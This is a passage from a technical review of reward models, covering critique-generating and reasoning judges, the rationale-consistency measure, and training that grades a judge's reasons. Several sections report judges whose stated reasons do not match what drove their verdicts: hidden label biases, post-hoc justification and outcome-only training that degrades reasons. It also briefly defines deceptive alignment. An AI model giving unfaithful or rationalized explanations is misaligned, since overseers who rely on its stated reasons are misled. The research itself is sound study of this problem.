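3. It learns to score the responses, given its own critiques, while continuing to practice writing them.

With $c_w$ and $c_l$ for the critiques of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss in the last step is

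$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,c_w)-r(x,y_l,c_l)\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\big[\log p(c_w \mid x,y_w)+\log p(c_l \mid x,y_l)\big]$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with critiques added to the input. The second term keeps the model able to write critiques, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term.

On RewardBench, CLoud beat scalar models trained on the same pairs by 4.65 points with an 8B base model and by 5.84 with a 70B one. Ankner and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses to every Arena-Hard prompt. The win rate of CLoud's picks was 1.84 points higher than that of the scalar model's at 8B and 0.89 points higher at 70B, so most of the gain in accuracy did not carry over to choosing responses. The same 405B model labeled the training pairs, wrote the critiques and judged Arena-Hard.

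When the researchers skipped the second step and trained the score on the larger model's critiques, accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B. That drop would put the 8B model about a point below a scalar model with no critiques. It had learned to score responses using the larger model's critiques but had to rely on its own when tested.

NVIDIA's Pairwise Justifier had the same problem. It learned to reach verdicts from text written by people, but then had to reach them from its own text. Its poor result may therefore reflect this mismatch more than the value of human reasons.

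### Critiques that another model writes

Having the same outside model write critiques during training and afterwards also avoids the mismatch. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) at Cohere had a language model write a short critique of each response, appended it to the response, and trained an ordinary scalar reward model on the combined text. The reward model doesn't write anything itself, so every response it scores later needs a critique from the same outside model.

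Adding critiques by GPT-4 Turbo to 5,000 human-labeled pairs raised the average of the four RewardBench category scores from 49.7% to 58.0% for a 7B base model and from 56.5% to 68.0% for a 35B one. Ye and colleagues state larger gains, of 16 and 14 points, which don't match their category scores. Critiques by weak models helped less, and those by a 7B chat model lowered the 7B reward model's average.

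The third reward model started from Command R, a 35B model that had already been through preference training. Without critiques, its accuracy averaged 69.5%. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised this by about one point, while critiques from the other five critics lowered it by four to eight points. On PandaLM, a second test set, critiques from all six critics lowered accuracy. Critiques seem to have given the base models an understanding of quality that Command R already had.

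Ye and colleagues' best-known claim is that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. They base this on a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques, which scored higher than models trained on up to 200,000 pairs without critiques. The ratio depends heavily on which model writes the critiques. By the same method, a critique by Command R+, Cohere's larger model, is worth about 18 pairs, and one by Command R about 12. At 200,000 pairs, adding Command R+ critiques made almost no difference.

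Even the claim for GPT-4 Turbo's critiques is hard to reconcile with the category scores. With 5,000 plain pairs, the 35B model got 25% on Chat, far below chance. Ye and colleagues report that accuracy on Chat reached 91% with 10,000 pairs. If that holds without critiques, the gain on Chat alone would raise the plain model's average to about 73%, above the 68% achieved with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. The critiques may have only replaced the few thousand extra pairs that the model needed to stop failing on ordinary chat.

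They also tried to show that critiques do more than pass on the critic's knowledge. They asked Command R+ to score the test responses directly from 0 to 10, and it got only 6.7% of the Reasoning pairs right, far below the reward models that used its critiques. But a tie counted as wrong, and two solutions to a problem can easily get the same whole number, so the low score probably reflects ties more than a lack of knowledge. Letting Command R+ write a critique first raised its accuracy to 36.9%.

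### The same pairs and the same base model

The best-matched comparison is in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, by Yu, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025). They retrained the earlier designs on their own preference pairs, starting each from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and added a new design, Critic-RM, that needs no stronger teacher model. Before this training, the model writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers drop any pair in which the preferred response doesn't get the higher average. They then have the model either summarize the remaining critiques or rate them and keep the best two. Training begins with critiques alone and gradually shifts to the reward, since reward models tend to overfit when they are trained repeatedly on the same pairs.

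| Design | RewardBench, one critique | RewardBench, average of 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 86.4 | – |
| Scalar model with synthetic critiques as input | 87.3 | – |
| CLoud | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| Critic-RM, summarized critiques | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 90.5 | 91.0 |

CLoud beat a scalar model by only 1.2 points here, compared with 5.84 in its developers' own test. Ankner and colleagues started from a base model without instruction training, while Yu and colleagues started from one that could already follow instructions and judge responses reasonably well. As with Command R, critiques helped less when the starting model was better.

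Critic-RM gained more, but some of that gain may have come from its filter, which dropped every pair where the model's own scores contradicted the label. This removes mistaken labels, which could help a scalar model too. Yu and colleagues found that Critic-RM did considerably worse without the filter, but they don't report a scalar model trained on only the pairs that passed it.

They also report that Critic-RM needed only 10% of the labeled pairs to beat the standard scalar model. This is not very surprising, because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0% as a judge before any of this training, 2.4 points below the trained scalar model. Critic-RM can use that ability from the start through its critiques, whereas a scalar model has to learn its output layer from scratch.

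Better training pairs can improve a reward model's accuracy more than critiques do. NVIDIA's plain scalar model, built on the same base model as Critic-RM, scored 91.5 on RewardBench after training on fewer than 7,000 carefully labeled pairs. Critic-RM scored half a point lower with 32 critiques per response.

### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

RewardBench differs from most of these training sets, so a gain there could mean that reasons help a reward model only on unfamiliar pairs. Mahan and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained scalar models, a generative model that writes only the label, and a generative model that reasons before it writes the label. They trained the last with DPO on its own correct and incorrect judgments.

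Before training, the model agreed with 52.3% of the labels in UltraFeedback and 60.6% of those in RewardBench when it gave only a verdict. When it wrote reasons first and the researchers took a majority vote, agreement rose to 67.8% and 75.2%. The same weights produced both sets of results, so neither supervision nor the base model can explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence that extra computation by itself improves verdicts.

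Training on UltraFeedback labels removed the reasoning model's advantage on that dataset. The scalar models, the label-only model and the reasoning model all scored 73% to 74% on new UltraFeedback pairs. On RewardBench, the reasoning model scored 81.9% and the label-only model 78.9%. However, the reasoning model's score used a majority vote over 32 judgments, which Mahan and colleagues say added 3.8 points. With one judgment per pair, the two models might have tied.

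Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems, and tested on the Reasoning category of RewardBench, which covers similar skills with different problems.

| Model | New UltraInteract pairs | RewardBench Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, writes reasons | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Scalar (Bradley-Terry) | about 94 | below 50 |
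| Generative, label only | about 94 | 70.8 |
| Generative, reasons first | 90.2 | 87.2 |

The reasoning model scored about four points below the label-only model on familiar pairs and 16 points above it on unfamiliar ones. Voting added about five points here, far too little to explain the gap. The scalar model had evidently learned something that predicted the label in UltraInteract but not elsewhere. Outside reasoning tasks, though, all the trained models did worse than the untrained judge, which scored 78.0%. The reasoning model came closest, at 75.0%.

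Yu and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. On CrossEval, a benchmark of tasks that combine several abilities, their scalar model scored 70.1%, lower than the untrained judge at 71.8%. CLoud scored 72.0%, and the two versions of Critic-RM scored 73.0% and 74.7%. On two other datasets, Critic-RM beat the scalar model by one to three points.

A reward model learns from labels which features predict the winner in one collection of pairs, and a scalar model may learn little else. A model that writes reasons has to write about each new pair, which draws on what it learned in pretraining. This would explain why its advantage is largest on unfamiliar pairs. It would also mean that the effect doesn't require human-written reasons, because Mahan and colleagues' models learned only from labels and their own text.

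### Larger models

A comparison from January 2026 suggests that small models gain less from reasoning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) tested scalar and generative reward models from several developers on seven benchmarks. The table gives the average over all seven.

| Reward model | 7B or 8B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, prompted as a judge | 52.1 | 66.7 | – |
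| RM-R1 | 57.6 | 70.4 | – |
| Reward Reasoning Model | 59.0 | 70.1 | – |
| Best scalar model of that size | 68.7 | – | 71.8 |

The best small scalar model scores almost ten points higher than the small generative models. But generative models gain 11 to 13 points from 7B to 32B, while scalar models gain only three from 8B to 70B. The Alibaba team trained another 32B generative model partly by grading its reasons against human critiques, and it beat the 70B scalar model with a score of 73.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative reward models benefit more from size.

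The untrained judge in the first row gains 14.6 points from 7B to 32B, more than either trained model. Reward training added five to seven points at 7B but less than four at 32B. The steep rise therefore comes from the base model, which gets much better at reasoning as it grows, and not from reward training.

The two kinds of model also have different bases, as the generative models here derive from Qwen and the scalar ones mostly from Llama. At about 8B, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama scored 57.6% without reward training, 5.4 points more than the 7B one built on Qwen. The choice of base model could therefore account for about half of the scalar models' lead at that size. The scalar models also come from different developers with different training data. RewardBench 2 is a large exception to the average, since two 8B scalar models scored about 80% on it, while the 32B versions of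 RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model scored about 73%.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) removed the difference in base models by using Qwen3 throughout. Among creative-writing judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, those that reasoned first were more accurate at every size than those that only gave an answer. This is a little surprising, since the labels came from a 32B judge that gave answers without reasoning.

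The comparison used the same data and base model for both kinds of judge but different training methods. The answer-only judges learned to imitate the label, while the reasoning judges learned with GRPO. The training method made a large difference. A 4B reasoning judge scored 60.0% before training, 60.7% after imitating its own correct judgments, and 64.7% after imitating the reasoning of a 32B model. With GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts, it reached 83.2%. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning added about five points and GRPO added 23, so at least in this case, better supervision of the reasons explains very little of the gain.

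### What the extra accuracy costs

NVIDIA's researchers estimate that once a scalar model has processed the responses, its verdict takes about as much computation as generating one token, while the Pairwise Justifier can need to generate hundreds. They recommend the Pairwise Justifier mainly for helping people judge responses, where the explanation is useful.

Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose a prompt and two responses take up 1,000 tokens and the reasons 300. An 8B judge that writes reasons once then does 30% more computation than an 8B scalar model, although it takes much longer because it writes one token at a time. With 32 judgments, it processes 10,600 tokens and does more computation than a 70B scalar model. A comparison at equal computation would therefore set Mahan and colleagues' 8B judge with 32 votes against a scalar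 model about ten times its size.

CLoud looks better by this measure. Its 8B version beat the 70B scalar model on RewardBench's Chat and Safety categories, using about a sixth of the computation if each critique takes 200 tokens. However, it also benefited from training on the 405B model's critiques.

Averaging several critiques is a poor use of computation for CLoud. Using up to 16 raised its accuracy on Reasoning by at most 0.7 points and did not improve accuracy in the other categories. The gain was consistent only for answers of one or two sentences. For longer answers, accuracy began to fall after eight critiques. In Yu and colleagues' tests, 32 critiques added about a point at most. A second critique from the same model often contains the same mistake, so one critique gives most of the benefit.

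Developers can also save computation by skipping the reasons on easy pairs. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a judge that uses its own uncertainty to decide when to reason. It runs five decodings in parallel and checks their consistency against a threshold of 0.8.

The extra computation needed to write reasons matters most when a reward model trains a policy, because it then has to judge every response the policy writes. The extra accuracy may not produce a better policy. Raychev and colleagues used their judges to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better one. The 32B judge that had supplied the labels then rated the policies. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating, although that judge was less accurate than the one that wrote reasons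 first. The average gap was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons.

The 32B judge may favor policies trained by judges like itself, since it also answers without reasoning and belongs to the same model family. Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, and it preferred the story from the policy trained by an answer-only judge in 42 pairs, which is close to chance. This suggests that the reasoning judges' higher accuracy did not lead to better stories, even though they used more computation for every pair they judged.

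## Do reward models reach the right verdict for the reasons people gave?

A preference pair has only two possible winners, so a reward model can often pick the better response for a reason unrelated to why people preferred it.

Suppose a judge finds the real difference between the responses in 40% of pairs and guesses in the rest. Half its guesses are right, so its outcome accuracy is 70%, and 43% of its correct verdicts are guesses. If a model solves 40% of AIME problems, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and guesses on the rest, only about one in 670 of its correct answers is a guess.

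A shortcut can hide the problem even better than guessing can. If the judge picks the longer response whenever it finds no real difference, and people preferred the longer response in 70% of those pairs, its accuracy rises to 82%. But 51% of its correct verdicts then depend on length, so a smaller share rests on sound reasons than when it guessed.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

Two teams at Alibaba measured this in early 2026, one led by Zongqi Wang and the other by Binghai Wang. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which Zongqi Wang's team published in January, compared mathematics with preference judgments. The team had models solve problems from MATH-500 and judge pairs of responses from HelpSteer3. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the models' solutions with reference solutions, and their critiques with the annotators' comments.

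In mathematics, correct answers almost never came with invalid solutions. On preference pairs, however, critiques were flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from a 7B version of RM-R1. Wrong verdicts nearly always came with flawed critiques, as expected, because a critique that gave the annotators' reasons would usually have led to their verdict.

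In one example, a user asks what caused the French Revolution. Response A lists economic crisis, inequality, Enlightenment ideas and war debts, while response B mainly blames the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge rated both as factually correct and picked A because it was better structured. The annotator also preferred A, but because B was historically inaccurate. A policy trained with this judge would get the same reward for improving its structure as for improving its historical accuracy.

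### Counting the human reasons that a model recovers

A yes-or-no grade for the whole critique doesn't show how much the judge missed. In February, Binghai Wang and colleagues introduced a finer measure, rationale consistency, and a procedure called MetaJudge for computing it. They started from the lists of separate reasons that GPT-5 had extracted from annotators' comments. The model under test lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. For each human reason, another language model, the evaluator, scores how well one of the tested model's reasons covers it. The score $s_{ij}$ is 1 if model reason $j$ fully covers human reason $i$, and 0 if it contradicts the human reason or is too vague to locate the problem. Partial matches score between 0 and 1.

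Each reason can be used only once. Without this rule, a broad statement such as "B follows the instructions better" might earn credit for several human reasons at the same time. Let $R_k$ be the list of human reasons for pair $k$, and let $\pi$ be a way of matching the two lists one to one. Over $N$ pairs, rationale consistency is

$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|R_k|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

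The maximum means that the model is scored on the most favorable matching of its reasons to the human reasons. Suppose there are two of each. The model's first reason scores 1 on the first human reason and 0.75 on the second, while its second reason scores 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second. Pairing them in order gives a total of 1, and swapping the pairs gives 1.25, so the model scores 1.25 out of 2, or 0.625.

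The paper's main example is a request for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". Response A offers four slogans with hashtags. Response B offers three slogans under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The annotators preferred B, and their comments contain four points:

- A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit an ad.
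- A exceeds 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and its smaller model o3-mini both picked B. The larger model recovered all four points except the hashtags, for a score of 75%. The smaller model scored 0%, and the reasons shown for it are that B announces its character limit, uses emoji and labels its options clearly. It mentioned the limit but relied on B's heading instead of checking the lengths.

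The example also shows how much depends on the annotators' reading of the task. The user never said whether the limit of 100 was in characters or words. Three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters, but only if the hashtags are counted. A judge that read the limit as 100 words would have had no reason to make the third complaint.

Binghai Wang and colleagues tested 19 recent models on HelpSteer3-Atomic, and the best scored only about 0.4 on consistency. Consistency generally rose with accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's despite similar accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash likewise matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but scored well below it on consistency.

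### What outcome-only training does to the reasons

Outcome-only training can make a model's reasons worse. In an experiment by Binghai Wang and colleagues, it lowered a generative reward model's rationale consistency from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3-Atomic and from 0.239 to 0.168 on CW-Atomic, the creative-writing benchmark. Including a grade for the reasons in the reward reversed the decline. The outcome reward rose almost identically with and without that grade, so a developer who tracked only accuracy during training would have seen no difference between the two runs.

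To see what had changed, they had DeepSeek-R1 check each reason for seven flaws:

| Flaw | What the reason does |
|---|---|
| Style only | discusses format, length or tone, not content |
| Generic correctness | calls a response more correct without evidence |
| Generic relevance | calls a response more relevant without pointing to anything in it |
| Single-sided praise | praises one response without comparing it with the other |
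| Unfalsifiable | makes a claim that the two responses can't confirm or refute |
| Non sequitur | draws a conclusion that doesn't follow |
| Contradiction | conflicts with another reason on the list |

Single-sided praise rose from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0%, by far the largest increase. Reasons about style alone and unfalsifiable reasons also became more common. Binghai Wang and colleagues suggest that the model often picks the winner first and then praises it. That may be true, but the text alone can't show when the model decided. A simpler explanation is that finding the exact error in a program takes work, and outcome-only training gives no extra reward for it.

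Zongqi Wang and colleagues found similar language in their outcome-only model. Its critiques on HelpSteer3 used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for a model that had also learned from human critiques. The outcome-only model used words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" more often, while the other model used more words such as "incorrect", "unrelated" and "unusable". The problem may extend beyond judges, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the same criticism of language models in general. Its tests include asking a second model to predict the answer from the reasoning.

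Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Align* that the decline is less regular than these results suggest. They measured the share of correct verdicts whose reasons miss the decisive point in a reference explanation. The table gives their results on HelpSteer3.

| Reward model | Outcome accuracy | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 72.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only training | 72.9 | 44.6 |
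| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only training | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| RM-R1, 32B, after imitating o3 and Claude | 75.1 | 32.9 |
| RM-R1, 32B, from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2 | 50.7 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Outcome-only training clearly worsened the 14B model's reasons, raising the mismatch rate by seven to nine points on all three benchmarks. The 8B model's reasons hardly changed, with the rate falling slightly on HelpSteer3 and rising by one or two points on the other two.

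The three 32B models are about equally accurate, but their mismatch rates range from 32.9% to 59.0%. The version of RM-R1 that imitated o3 and Claude has the lowest rate. Imitation barely raised its accuracy but may have improved its reasons much more. The models also have different starting points, so imitation may not explain the whole gap.

### How far to trust the measures

Rationale consistency measures whether a model identifies the faults that annotators noticed, which isn't quite the same as whether it chose for the same reason. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that the best models judge 60% of pairs for the wrong reasons. The human lists average 4.37 points, so a judge that names only the one decisive error scores about 0.23, even though Lai and colleagues would count its reasons as sound. Some points on the human lists also aren't reasons for the verdict. In the advertising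 example, the fourth point criticizes B, the response that won.

The lists are also incomplete, and a valid reason that isn't on the list gets no credit. In the earlier pair about Margaret Thatcher and "Geoffrey Hurd", GPT-5, acting as the judge, produced all three points on the human list, plus the objection that the first response turned to Geoffrey Howe and overlooked Douglas Hurd. That objection was probably the most useful comment on the pair, but it got no credit because the annotator's own comment about Douglas Hurd was not on the list.

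HelpSteer3-Atomic keeps only criticisms, so a model that switches from criticism to praise tends to lose points even if it judges just as carefully. That could explain some of the fall from 0.251 to 0.211, but probably not all of it, because the fall was larger on CW-Atomic, which keeps some praise.

The most important missing number is the score a human annotator would get. Three annotators typically contributed to each list. If each named half the points on it, a single annotator would score about 0.5, and the best models would be close to human performance. If a typical annotator would score 0.8, the best models would be well below human performance. Binghai Wang and colleagues conclude from the low scores that language models can't yet replace people as a source of reasons, but that conclusion is premature without a human score.

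Language models also do the matching. Binghai Wang and colleagues replaced their evaluator with DeepSeek-R1 and got almost the same scores ($R^2 = 0.983$, where 1 is a perfect linear fit), but both models could be making the same mistakes.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues checked their matching against human labels on 49 critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels on 45 of them when it compared each critique's main points with those of the annotators. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Without seeing the human critiques, Gemini agreed on only 36 and GPT-4o mini on 13. GPT-4o mini's result is far lower than expected by chance, presumably because it accepted most critiques that sounded reasonable. Plausible reasons can evidently mislead the models that grade them, and giving those models human comments for comparison is a good way to prevent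 this.

Different definitions of a flawed reason give quite different rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26.1% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 according to Zongqi Wang and colleagues, but for 12.4% according to Lai and colleagues. In the first study, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own critiques. In the second, Gemini 3 Pro combined the annotators' comments into reference explanations and matched the critiques against them. Gemini 3 Pro's own rate was 5.6%, the lowest of any model, which is unsurprising given its role in the evaluation. Lai and colleagues checked its matching against human judgments on 53 cases and found good agreement, but all 53 critiques came from Qwen3-14B, so the check can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro favors reasons that resemble its own.

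Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several sound arguments can support the same verdict, but consider this a small problem in practice. The strongest models nearly always match the reference reasons, which suggests to them that the right reasons are fairly objective. But for two of their three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons from only the pair and its label. Agreement on those benchmarks shows that strong language models explain a choice in similar ways, but it isn't evidence about why the people who made the choice preferred that response.

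Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute numbers. Models ranked similarly by rationale consistency on HelpSteer3-Atomic and CW-Atomic (rank correlation 0.85), although the two benchmarks have different annotators and kinds of text.

Binghai Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", which is misleading. In AI safety the term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training so it can pursue other goals later. The results for o3-mini don't suggest anything like that, since a model can give a poor reason for a correct choice without hiding anything.

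### Do a judge's reasons cause its verdict?

Even a perfect score for rationale consistency would not show that the reasons influenced the choice. A judge could prefer a response because it is longer, then look for faults in the other one and list exactly those the annotators found. To test this, researchers have to change something and see whether the verdict changes too.

One approach is to change an irrelevant detail and keep the responses the same. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an experiment that attached labels to responses and then swapped them. Judges favored responses dated 2025 over those dated 1950, and those labeled as human over those labeled as written by a language model. An honest explanation should mention a label that changes the verdict, but the paper calls the bias "unacknowledged".

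Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran a similar test on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, a language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was better. The researchers labeled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarizing program. After the judge gave its verdict, they told it that the labels were swapped. Judges that gave a verdict with a short explanation changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, even though the summaries stayed the same.

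The explanations changed even when the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations written with and without labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is suspiciously large, since two unrelated texts would normally be only about 0.5 apart by their formula. The finding that the explanations changed is therefore more credible than the reported size of the change.

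Stronger judges with access to tools can go wrong in a similar way. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) classifies the cases where a cue turned an agent judge's correct verdict into a wrong one. Agent judges can run checks before deciding. In some cases, the judge made claims that its own checks didn't support. In others, it skipped a decisive check that it had run when there was no cue.

These experiments show that something other than the stated reasons can determine a verdict, but several experiments that change the reasons themselves suggest that reasons also have an effect. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports on 14 judges that assessed answers with and without an explanation. A plausible explanation for a wrong answer lowered the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely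 incorrect" once these came with such an explanation. They accepted only 10% when the explanation gave no support for the answer, so most of the effect came from the argument rather than the extra text. But two of the strongest judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

A single word or number in the text a judge reads can change its verdict. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested four judges that used a reference text to check the values a model had passed to a software tool. When the researchers replaced the correct value in that text with a wrong one, the judges' accuracy on two benchmarks fell from over 92 to between 43 and 78, where guessing would score 50. Accuracy stayed above 80 on a third benchmark, where the wrong values were easier to recognize.

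The reasons in both of these experiments came from outside the judge, and a judge might treat its own reasons differently. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tests a model's own justifications in fact-checking. It uses a diffusion model, which can fill in the words of a text in any order, so the test could fix a wrong verdict in advance and have the model write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the correct answer. When the justification was fixed instead, the verdict depended strongly on its quality. Without either intervention, the model settled on a verdict within the first few steps, wrote a justification, and then relied on it, so the reasons can both result from an early verdict and help keep it in place.

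Ordinary language models also often settle on an answer early. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activations before it wrote any reasoning. Pushing those activations toward another answer changed the model's answer. When the new answer was wrong, the model sometimes invented facts to support it and sometimes wrote reasoning that didn't support it. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) applies similar edits to 41 generative judges and changes their verdicts, but says this doesn't establish what a judge used to reach its original verdict.

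Removing the reasons altogether gives mixed results. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges that had to give a verdict without an explanation generally became less consistent. On hard comparisons, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B got much worse, while a few of the best stayed stable or improved slightly. But removal is a crude test because it also removes the extra computation involved in writing an explanation. *CRoS* (2026) similarly argues that when a test cuts a model's reasoning short, the answer may change because information is missing, even if the argument played no part.

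A judge can also ignore reasons that it has just written. In one test in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a judge listed the evidence for and against a claim and could refer to the list when giving its verdict. When the evidence conflicted, judges sometimes chose one side, even though they had listed points for the other and could have reported the conflict.

No one in these experiments edited the reasons written by a reward model trained on preference pairs, although this would be easy. For the French Revolution pair, researchers could replace the judge's remark about A's structure with the annotator's remark about B's inaccuracy, then with a false remark that A is inaccurate, and let the model give its verdict each time. If it picked A with all three remarks, the reasons would have had no effect on its choice.

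Developers can also force a judge to use its reasons. Tapwal and colleagues had judges write notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations, before giving a verdict. The judges couldn't change the notes afterwards and had to score the summaries from them alone. When the researchers corrected the labels, these judges changed their verdict in only 5% to 22% of cases. Telling judges to consider the same four criteria without locking any notes barely helped, as those judges still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. However, their printed prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so they aren't a fair example of judges that reason first.

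Judges with locked notes also called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties when they saw no labels, and a judge that sees no difference has little reason to switch sides. Ties can't be the whole explanation, because judges given only the criteria called 71% to 84% of the pairs ties and still changed most of their verdicts once labels were added. Locking the notes makes the verdict more likely to follow from them, but the notes can still be wrong or miss what an annotator would have noticed.

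## What changes when a reward model is graded on its reasons as well as its verdict?

Locking a judge's notes makes it use its reasons but doesn't improve them. To improve them, developers can grade the reasons during training and include the grade in the reward. The two Alibaba teams that had found flawed reasons behind correct verdicts both tried this in early 2026, and both reported more accurate verdicts and better policies than with outcome-only training. A different group tested the two methods in October 2026 and found almost no advantage.

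### Multiplying the verdict by the reasons

Binghai Wang and colleagues had the reward model list its reasons in order of importance and then give its verdict. A second language model matched this list one to one with the reasons in HelpSteer3's human comments, as it would to compute rationale consistency. The score for the match is average precision, which also depends on the order of the list. Suppose there are $H$ human reasons and the model lists $K$. Let $m(k)$ be 1 if the model's $k$th reason matches a human one and 0 if it doesn't, and let $P(k)$ be the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. The reward is

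$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k)\,m(k)$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

If a pair has four human reasons and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, $P(1)$ is 1 and $P(3)$ is 2/3, so the reward for a correct verdict is (1 + 0.667)/4, or 0.417. If the model's fourth and fifth reasons match instead, $P(4)$ is 1/4 and $P(5)$ is 2/5, and the reward is 0.163. Both lists recover half of the human reasons, but the reward is about two and a half times as large when the matches come early. The formula doesn't weight the human reasons by importance, so matching a minor complaint counts as much as matching the decisive error.

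Average precision also encourages long lists. Extra reasons at the end don't lower the score if they fail to match, and they raise it if one does match. Wang and colleagues fixed the length of the lists when they tested models, but not during training.

### A bonus for agreeing with the annotators

Zongqi Wang and colleagues kept the ordinary reward for a right verdict and added a bonus of size $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for a critique similar enough to the human one:

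$$R = \begin{cases} 1+\lambda & \text{right verdict, } S > 0.5\\ 1 & \text{right verdict, } S \le 0.5\\ 0 & \text{wrong verdict}\end{cases}$$

The similarity $S$ is an F1 score, $S = 2pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ is precision (the share of the model's main arguments that match human ones) and $q$ is recall (the share of the human arguments that the model found). GPT-5 mini picks out the main arguments and matches them. It agreed with human labels on 42 of 49 critiques, so roughly one bonus decision in seven may be wrong.

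If the annotators found a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, GPT-5 mini counts only that error among their arguments. A model that lists the error and one other main argument has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so $S$ is 0.67 and the model gets the bonus. If it lists two other main arguments, $S$ is exactly 0.5 and it gets no bonus. The F1 score therefore discourages the long lists that average precision allows.

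The next table shows both rewards for four judgments of the same pair, with four human reasons and $\lambda = 1$. The numbers in parentheses are the relative values GRPO computes from these rewards.

| Judgment | Outcome-only | Multiplied reward | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, three reasons, the first and third match | 1 (+0.58) | 0.417 (+1.60) | 2 (+1.41) |
| Right verdict, five reasons, the fourth and fifth match | 1 (+0.58) | 0.163 (+0.10) | 1 (0) |
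| Right verdict, no matches | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−0.85) | 1 (0) |
| Wrong verdict | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−0.85) | 0 (−1.41) |

Under the multiplied reward, a right verdict without matching reasons earns no more than a wrong verdict. This is harsh on a model that gives a valid reason no annotator wrote down. With the bonus, a right verdict always earns at least one point more than a wrong one.

### Predicting the bonus where no human critique exists

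Zongqi Wang and colleagues trained on 164,062 pairs, only 36,255 of which came with human critiques. For the rest they used MetaRM, a copy of the reward model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number. MetaRM takes the prompt, both responses and the model's critique, and predicts the reward the critique would have received if a human critique had been available.

The team first trained MetaRM on critiques from the untrained reward model. Each step of the main training then went as follows:

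1. The reward model writes eight critiques with verdicts for every pair in the batch.
2. GPT-5 mini compares critiques with the human ones where these exist, which gives their rewards.
3. MetaRM trains on those rewards.
4. The updated MetaRM predicts rewards for the remaining pairs.
5. GRPO updates the reward model on all of them.

For a right verdict, the bonus is the amount by which MetaRM's prediction exceeds 1. A prediction of 1.4 adds 0.4, and a prediction of 0.8 adds nothing. A wrong verdict gets 0 whatever MetaRM predicts.

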